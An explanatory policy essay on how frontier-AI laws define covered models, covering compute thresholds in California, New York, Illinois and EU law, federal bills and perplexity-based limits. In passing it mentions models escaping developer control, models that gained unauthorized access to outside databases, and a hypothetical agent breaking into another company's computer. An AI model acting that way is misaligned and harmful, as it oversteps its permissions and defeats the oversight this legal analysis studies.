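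A numerical threshold makes coverage depend on a fact rather than on the meaning of a word, so critics can no longer say that the law covers calculators. They argue instead that the threshold is a poor guide to danger, because harmless models will exceed it and dangerous ones may fall below it.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, engineers use a simple estimate:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

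Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words used in training. For each token, the computer calculates the model's prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^25. These parameter and token counts are roughly those of Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, and the results match the figures that the research group Epoch AI gives for them.

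Only the larger model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and neither reaches the American threshold. To reach it with 405 billion parameters, Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, half the figure for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model.

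| System | Training FLOP | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 0 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | about 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | about 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but outsiders often can't, because many companies don't publish the inputs. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Llama 3 70B's compute at 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, twice the EU threshold, when the real figure was below the threshold. Regulators therefore need the company's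 own records to settle close cases.

### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Its first draft covered models trained with compute above the 10^26 threshold, as well as models trained with less that had "similar general capability". *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reasonably objected that the capability test was largely unintelligible because the draft did not say which benchmark or what degree of similarity it meant. A later version dropped that test and required that the training run also cost more than $100 million. This made the bill clearer, but it could no longer cover a cheaply trained model that performed as well as an expensive one.

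The cost test would have narrowed the law as computation got cheaper, without an amendment, but this advantage got little attention. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. A run ten times larger would have cost hundreds of millions, so the $100 million floor would have excluded almost nothing at first. But computation gets cheaper every year, and once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the law would no longer have covered a model of that size.

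SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to take reasonable care against critical harms, and would have let the attorney general sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports similar criticism that the test would cover development well behind the frontier and miss small models that gain worrying abilities through efficient training.

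The point about small models is a weak reason to have no law, because a bill that misses them still covers the large ones, and a legislature can add the small ones later. The complaint about basic functions is stronger, since it concerns what the law would have required for covered models. An error in the threshold matters more when the duties are heavy, as SB 1047's were.

### SB 53 and its copies

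Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but different duties. It mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and it divides them into two tiers.

A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. For each new model, the developer must publish a short report that includes the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

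A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so companies avoid the kind of private lawsuits that followed California's wiretap law.

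The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the duties further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could easily get elsewhere. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that helped a thousand swindlers steal more than $1 million each would probably not meet the definition.

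New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the act originally had a $100 million cost floor and covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate large ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's language. Companies benefit from a single definition across states, but that definition is less accurate, because the cost floor would have narrowed it over time and the distillation provision would have covered small copies.

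Illinois enacted its own version, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that it also takes effect at the start of 2027 and draws on the other two laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law uses the same two tiers and $500 million threshold. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must have one from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither other state requires audits, so meeting the thresholds costs developers the most in Illinois.

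The three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is located. John Bailey, who compared the statutes in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), favors starting with mandatory disclosure, arguing that prescriptive rules cannot keep up with AI. That is a good argument for light duties, but it also counts against the definition, because the 10^26 compute threshold is itself a prescriptive rule about a fast-changing technology.

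### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations, and crossing it only creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of models below the threshold must still supply some documentation and have a copyright policy.

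The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the notice can include arguments that the model does not pose systemic risk after all. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new evidence.

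So the EU threshold shifts the burden of argument but doesn't settle whether a model is covered. A company can argue that its large but mediocre model should be exempt, and the Commission can bring in a small but capable one such as DeepSeek-V3. The American statutes allow neither. California treats a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations as a frontier model even if it performs badly, and excludes one trained with 9 × 10^25 however well it performs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nonetheless finds signs of agreement between the American and European approaches, because both require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

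The European flexibility takes more work because officials have to read the arguments and write the designations. A small company also may not know whether the Commission will designate its model. The enforcement powers are also stronger. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

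### A fixed line and a growing industry

The 10^26 figure comes from President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had crossed it then. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs had been growing about 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest run in the world would be about a twentieth of the largest run after two years and a hundredth after three.

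Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would exceed the threshold under three scenarios. The researchers estimated the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and training time. They then assumed that the sizes of other models relative to the largest would roughly follow the historical pattern, and counted those above the threshold.

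| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

The counts so far look closer to the conservative scenario. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included only two models estimated to be above 10^26, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it marked the second estimate as speculative. In the summer of 2026, Crowell & Moring still wrote that only "a handful" of models exceeded the threshold, while the median projection was about ten by the start of that year. But "a handful" is a law firm's description rather than a systematic count, and companies seldom publish their training compute, so the true number could be much higher.

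A fixed compute threshold can cover more models over time, as the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP has. In 2024 the European Commission described models with systemic risk as the work of a handful of companies. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers including the oil company Aramco, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Not all of these developers offer their models in Europe, but the category was already larger than the Commission had described.

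Maldonado calls this kind of overinclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The burden depends on the statute. In California, a small developer whose ordinary model crosses the compute threshold has to publish a page of basic facts that most developers publish anyway, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. The expensive duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the number of such companies need not grow as fast as the number of models over the threshold. Illinois will require audits, but only of the same large companies.

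A growing number of models above the compute threshold could cause more trouble for the EU, because its duties apply to a model regardless of the provider's revenue, and each new model above the threshold requires a notification and may lead to a dispute. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

### Small models that escape

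Errors below the threshold matter more, because the state laws impose no duties for a dangerous model that they miss. Distillation is the clearest example. Suppose a company uses the answers of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to train a smaller one with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold, though it may keep much of the large model's skill at a particular task. SB 53 counts the compute used for later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a small model trained from scratch on another's answers is probably not a modification of it. New York's original text covered this case, but the amended text does not.

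If the same company makes both models, the gap is modest, because the company already has duties for the large one and the law forbids it to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The case is harder when a different company collects answers from the large model's public service.

Specialized models can fall outside a frontier model law at any size. Biden's order set a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. SB 53 has no such threshold. It covers only models with broad training data and general output, so it would not cover a model trained solely to design viruses, even above 10^26 operations. Newsom had warned about such specialized models in the veto message a year before signing SB 53.

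### Compute spent after pretraining

The estimate of six operations per parameter per token describes pretraining, the first stage, in which a model trains on an enormous body of text. Companies now spend heavily on later stages too. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer's software adjusts it toward the successful ones, which takes computation both to produce the attempts and to adjust the model.

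SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. This closes an obvious loophole, but it means that a series of modifications can push a model past the threshold. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then improves it in three rounds of 10^25 each. The third round brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, perhaps months after the model's release, although that round changed the model no more than the two before it. The statute also does not specify whether the total includes compute spent on generating artificial training text, which could be large.

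A literal reader could find an absurd case in the counting rule. If the total includes "the original training run", then a student who downloads an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and adjusts it has made a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer excludes the student, because it depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the student has used almost none. The drawback is that it also excludes somebody who downloads the same model and strips out its safeguards. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another's model takes on the provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

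Neither approach counts the computation a model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, get much of their ability from this computation. Running the same model for longer can improve its answers without adding to its training compute, so Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores.

### A first filter

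Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept most of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defense of such thresholds. They argue that training compute is a crude measure of risk but a good way to decide which models deserve a closer look. More compute has generally meant more capable models, a company can calculate the figure before training, and evading the count is difficult without giving up capability. They recommend using compute as an initial filter, then evaluating the model itself to determine what safeguards it needs. On this view, some harmless models will exceed the threshold, which is acceptable if the next step places little burden on their developers.

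Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, that small models have repeatedly outperformed larger ones, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker wrote that policymakers who insist on a threshold should at least adjust it as the field changes and combine it with other measures of risk.

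Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Hooker's prediction about efficiency came true within months. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests, even though V3's training compute was only about a third of the EU's threshold. Reasoning models also moved a growing share of computation outside training. But the strongest models still come from the companies with the largest computing budgets, which is the pattern a filter depends on.

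Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) defend compute thresholds with reasoning models in mind in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, the Institute for Law & AI's response to a draft by the working group that Newsom asked to study frontier models. They point out that, for any fixed amount of computation at the time of answering, a model with more training tends to do better. They also compare the threshold to a speed limit, where nobody thinks driving at 66 miles an hour differs in kind from driving at 65. They therefore preferred compute thresholds, combined with capability tests, to thresholds based only on the developer.

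The state laws partly follow this design. SB 53 requires a large developer to set its own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and to test its models against them, so the compute threshold determines only who must do the testing. The tests will identify harmless models that the compute threshold covers, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that it leaves out. The EU's power to designate models closes part of this gap, and the states have no equivalent.

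### Counting companies instead

A threshold based on a model's features can miss models it fits poorly, so some people would rather base it on the company. A separate paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that compute criteria may quickly go out of date and are hard to update, so a law should focus on the large businesses that build the most powerful models. American law already regulates finance and insurance this way, and products in those industries also change quickly. A law that covers the company need not decide whether a distilled or specialized model counts, because everything the company builds falls under the same oversight.

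SB 53 uses company size only as a second test, so it gets the full advantages of neither approach. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue can train a model well above 10^26 operations without owing a safety framework, risk summaries or internal-use reports. A retailer or an oil company that trains a model just above that threshold owes all of them, because its $500 million in revenue can come from selling anything. Covering the retailer is defensible, since a rich company can afford the paperwork. But because a model's ability to help make a weapon does not depend on its developer's sales, exempting the startup isn't defensible if the purpose is to cover the most dangerous models.

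The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover. It notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

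### Who can move the line

Weil and colleagues thought updating was perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a fixed threshold becomes obsolete by default. They explained that legislators resist it because companies want to know in advance whether a law will apply to them, agencies may lack expertise, and a regulator with power over a definition may stretch it, as opponents say the Commodity Futures Trading Commission did with swaps. They suggested fixed review dates, a competent agency, and a clause stating the definition's purpose, so that an update cannot extend the law to unrelated subjects.

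California has moved away from delegating the power to change which models and developers its laws cover. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Amendments replaced that power with an annual report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

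The act gives the department good instructions for its recommendations. They should limit "frontier model" to models at the actual frontier, favor tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and match any federal definition that fits the act's purposes. This is nearly everything Weil and colleagues asked for, except that the legislature, rather than the department, has the power to make changes.

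The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on the definitions until June 1, 2026. That August, the state's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed, and the first was not due until the new year. The process has not yet changed a definition, but it may soon matter more. On November 18, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Heavier duties under the same definition would bring back the objection that helped defeat SB 1047, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then have to do more than provide a page of facts.

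Unlike California's department, the European Commission can change the threshold itself, by a delegated act, which is an EU rule that the statute authorizes the Commission to adopt and that the Parliament or Council can block. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission's answers to common questions list the threshold among the few parts of the Act that it can adapt without new legislation (European Commission, 2025). Its research center has done some of the groundwork, and in October 2025 the Commission announced six reports by outside experts on classifying general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

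When Maldonado compared the laws after Illinois had passed its own in July 2026, the EU's threshold was still 10^25, so the Commission had not by then used its power to change it. One reason for caution is that a single change would release many models at once. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025, 25 had numerical estimates, and only two of those were above the American figure of 10^26. If the Commission had adopted that figure that summer, the other 23, including GPT-4.5, would have lost the presumption, and its officials would have had to designate individually any they still thought dangerous.

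## Federal frontier bills: leaving the line to a regulator

California's legislature kept the power to change its threshold, and the EU gave that power to the Commission. Members of Congress have written bills that would leave even more to a regulator. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones as of early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

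None of the three bills is law, so only their text can be judged, and that text will probably change. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends a month later, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

An absurd-consequences argument against bills like these has to show what a regulator could do with the power, including a regulator the drafters would not have chosen.

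### What the bills fix and what they hand over

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill was the core of a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. The definitions discussed here come from the July text.

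That text, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts from the same broad 2020 definition of AI that the House used in 2025 when it tried to suspend state AI laws, but its duties depend on narrower terms. It defines "frontier model" as California's SB 53 does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

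Heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the government. A "very large" developer, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, must also hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess whether it is keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

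The spending test avoids a flaw in SB 53, which sorts frontier developers by revenue alone. The July text keeps a retailer that spends $200 million on AI out of the upper tiers and includes a startup with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in AI spending. But a startup that spends $5 billion and sells nothing falls outside the upper tiers, because the definition requires both revenue and spending. If it also does not release its model, it need not publish a report on the model.

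Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would have independent verification organizations do the testing.

The SAFE AI draft would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

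| Bill | Models covered | Fixed in the bill | Left to the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Starting thresholds, list of catastrophic harms, reporting deadlines | Raising the thresholds, minimum contents of safety frameworks, licenses for verifiers, emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | Evaluations and approvals |
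| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company | Government testing, liability to third parties | Safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, levels of human oversight, blocking releases |

Critics of the FRONTIER Act say it gives the regulator too little power. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. The July text supports this criticism. The regulator would decide what a safety framework must address, but each developer would choose its own "risk thresholds", the levels at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous. Hashim and colleagues find that the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

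Supporters answer that fixed rules would soon be wrong. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the policy group Fathom, argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, and said he preferred competing verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results. This is a good reason to keep technical standards out of a statute, but a weaker reason to stop an agency from setting them, because an agency can revise its own rules.

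### A threshold that only goes up

The July text expressly lets the new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, change who is covered by issuing regulations that raise the compute and money thresholds. The Under Secretary must consider doing so at least every two years. The stated aim is to include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account more efficient algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation.

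However, the Under Secretary can only raise the threshold, even if the criteria support lowering it. Suppose that by 2029 better algorithms let a company train a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The efficiency criterion would then support a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could only leave it unchanged. Raising the threshold can exempt harmless large models, but the more serious gap in the state laws was dangerous small models, which this power cannot be used to cover.

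The bill allows the regulator only to narrow its jurisdiction, which prevents the kind of expansion that the states accuse the Commodity Futures Trading Commission of pursuing with swaps. Obernolte and Franklin promoted the bill as restrained, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin describing a focus on "only" a handful of companies. That description fits the upper tiers, but the lightest duties apply to anyone above 10^26 operations, whatever the company's size, so the number of companies with those duties could grow unless the Under Secretary acts.

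An Under Secretary who disliked regulation could still abuse a one-way power by raising the threshold until the bill covered almost nobody. That would violate the criteria, but the exempted companies would have no reason to sue, and members of the public might struggle to convince a court that a high threshold had injured them.

The clause also contains a drafting error. It lets the Under Secretary change the figure in "subsection (l) of section 2", but the definitions in section 2 are numbered from 1 to 22. The drafters evidently switched from letters to numbers without updating the references, since "l" is the twelfth letter, "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, and the other references match in the same way. A court could easily correct this, and even Scalia and Garner would allow a departure from the text for this kind of technical mistake. Still, a company could use it to contest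 the first regulation.

### Triggers based on harm

Instead of counting compute, a law can cover models based on what they can do or what damage they could cause. Anthropic took this approach in a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

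These conditions are precise about the size of the harm, which answers most fears of overreach. No official could use them against a chatbot with unpopular opinions. But the harm must also be "imminent", and a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon may pose no imminent threat before release, because no one has access to it or has formed a plan. On a strict reading, the government could never block a release because of that risk, even though blocking works best before release.

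Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. If the administration already reviews models before release, a statute that allows blocking "only if" strict conditions hold could take away leverage that officials now have, even though Congress has passed no general law on blocking models. The draft would also have displaced some state laws, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reported that the draft would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model.

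An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June. Within days of the leak, the company promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, has the opposite weakness. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to do so for a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

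The word "can" sets a very low bar because, read literally, it covers any system able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that is. An AI system that manages a power grid would qualify, and so would a general model that is good at finding software flaws, even if its developer guards it well. The sponsors could remove most of this objection by requiring a material likelihood of harm.

The FRONTIER Act's July text combines both ideas, but the combination fails. Its list of catastrophic harms closely follows SB 53's and adds help with cyber weapons. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last about 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

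The definitions section describes an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster, which can be present for years while the disaster remains far off. Read literally, the definition makes any catastrophic risk a model poses today an imminent one, so the word "imminent" has no limiting effect. A court would probably try to give the word some effect. Changing the definition to "a present or impending catastrophic harm" would fix the problem.

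### Who decides before release

A company can calculate its training compute with one multiplication, but determining whether a model meets a harm trigger before anyone has used it requires estimating a chain of uncertain quantities.

If ten million people use a model and one in a million of them tries to make a biological weapon, there will be ten attempts. If tests with volunteers suggest that the model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, or by 0.9 percentage points, then it adds roughly a 9 percent chance of at least one success. That figure falls to about 0.9 percent if only one user in ten million tries, and rises to about 60 percent if one in a hundred thousand does. Evaluators can measure how much the model helps, but the added risk depends mostly on how many people will misuse it, which no laboratory test measures.

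A harm trigger gives much power to whoever estimates the harm. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The Kill Switch Act would give the judgment to a cabinet secretary. The FRONTIER Act would start with the developer's own thresholds, have a licensed verifier check the largest developers at least every six months, and leave the emergency order to the Secretary of Commerce. MONITOR would require approval for each release, and the SAFE AI draft would place the government's own testers on site.

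Schiff argues for outside judgment because Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and failed. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praises the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and calls for a law requiring them at every company, not only those that volunteer. Licensing burdens the developers of harmless models, who have to wait for permission. Under emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act, the government has to notice a dangerous model and prove its case in time. A licensing law can limit the wait with a short deadline after which an application counts as approved, but that would bring back the weakness that let Kalshi list its own contracts when the regulator did nothing.

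Even a verifier with full access needs a standard to apply. The standard in the July text is whether a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no upper limit on the risk. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, an expected loss of 50,000 lives. If its developer credibly expects it to save 60,000 lives through medical research, the model passes on a simple count of lives.

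Most people would call that result absurd, yet it follows from the bill's text. A defender could answer that governments accept some risk of disaster from dams and laboratories for their benefits. The better answer is that the Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for these assessments and could include a ceiling in them. It is unclear whether the bill allows a ceiling, however, because a developer could object that Congress chose a balancing test.

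### Would the SAFE AI draft end open-weight models?

Some companies publish a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. One objection to the SAFE AI draft is that it would end this practice.

The argument applies even without a ban on publishing weights. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor the copies or switch them off, as it could with a model on its own servers, and others may have stripped out the safeguards. If the company is liable for unintended actions by every copy, for as long as copies exist, no sensible board would approve publication. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which is impossible for copies on other people's machines.

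Hashim and colleagues mention no ban on publishing weights in their account of the draft, so the objection depends on how far the liability extends. That depends on whose intention counts, and on whether a model still belongs to its developer after somebody else has altered it. If a criminal directs a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the model does what its user intended but not what its developer intended. If nobody intended the action, as when an agent told to tidy some files breaks into another company's computer, holding the developer liable is much easier to defend. For altered models, Europe's one-third rule of thumb would not help much, because removing safeguards takes far less compute than that.

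The claim that the draft would end open-weight publishing is therefore too strong, but the draft could end it for the most capable models if courts read the liability broadly or CAISI set standards that only a closed model can meet. Adding a sentence that limits liability for other people's modifications would remove much of this risk, but it would leave some victims with only an anonymous person to sue.

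The FRONTIER Act's July text handles the release of model weights better. It treats release as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and it requires developers to secure only their "nonpublic" weights. The drafters clearly expected some companies to publish their weights.

The case the SAFE AI sponsors made when they released an outline on November 19 does not address open weights. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she described the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and stressed that the bill could adapt as the technology changed. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, thought it would give companies clear rules. Adaptability and clear rules conflict here, because a publisher of weights cannot take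 a model back when the rules change.

### The search for something to measure

The SAFE AI draft would also let CAISI require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". An agency needs a measurable quantity to enforce such a limit, and the first draft of California's SB 1047 did not provide one.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested yardstick, which The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) credits to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If it gave the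 actual words the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then:

Perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose the model gives four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

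Perplexity has two advantages over compute as a legal trigger. It measures the trained model rather than the compute used to train it, so an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 would not be treated more leniently for having used less. A regulator could also run the test itself on a secret text, without relying on the company's records.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity would lead companies to improve their models in ways the limit does not cover.

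A perplexity limit is easy to game because a company near it would want its model to look worse than it is. If a model gives the right word a probability of 90 percent each time, its perplexity is about 1.11. The company could spread out the probabilities so that the right word gets 60 percent, which raises the perplexity to about 1.67. The model would still rank the right word first every time and would be just as useful. A regulator could forbid this trick but would then have to look for others.

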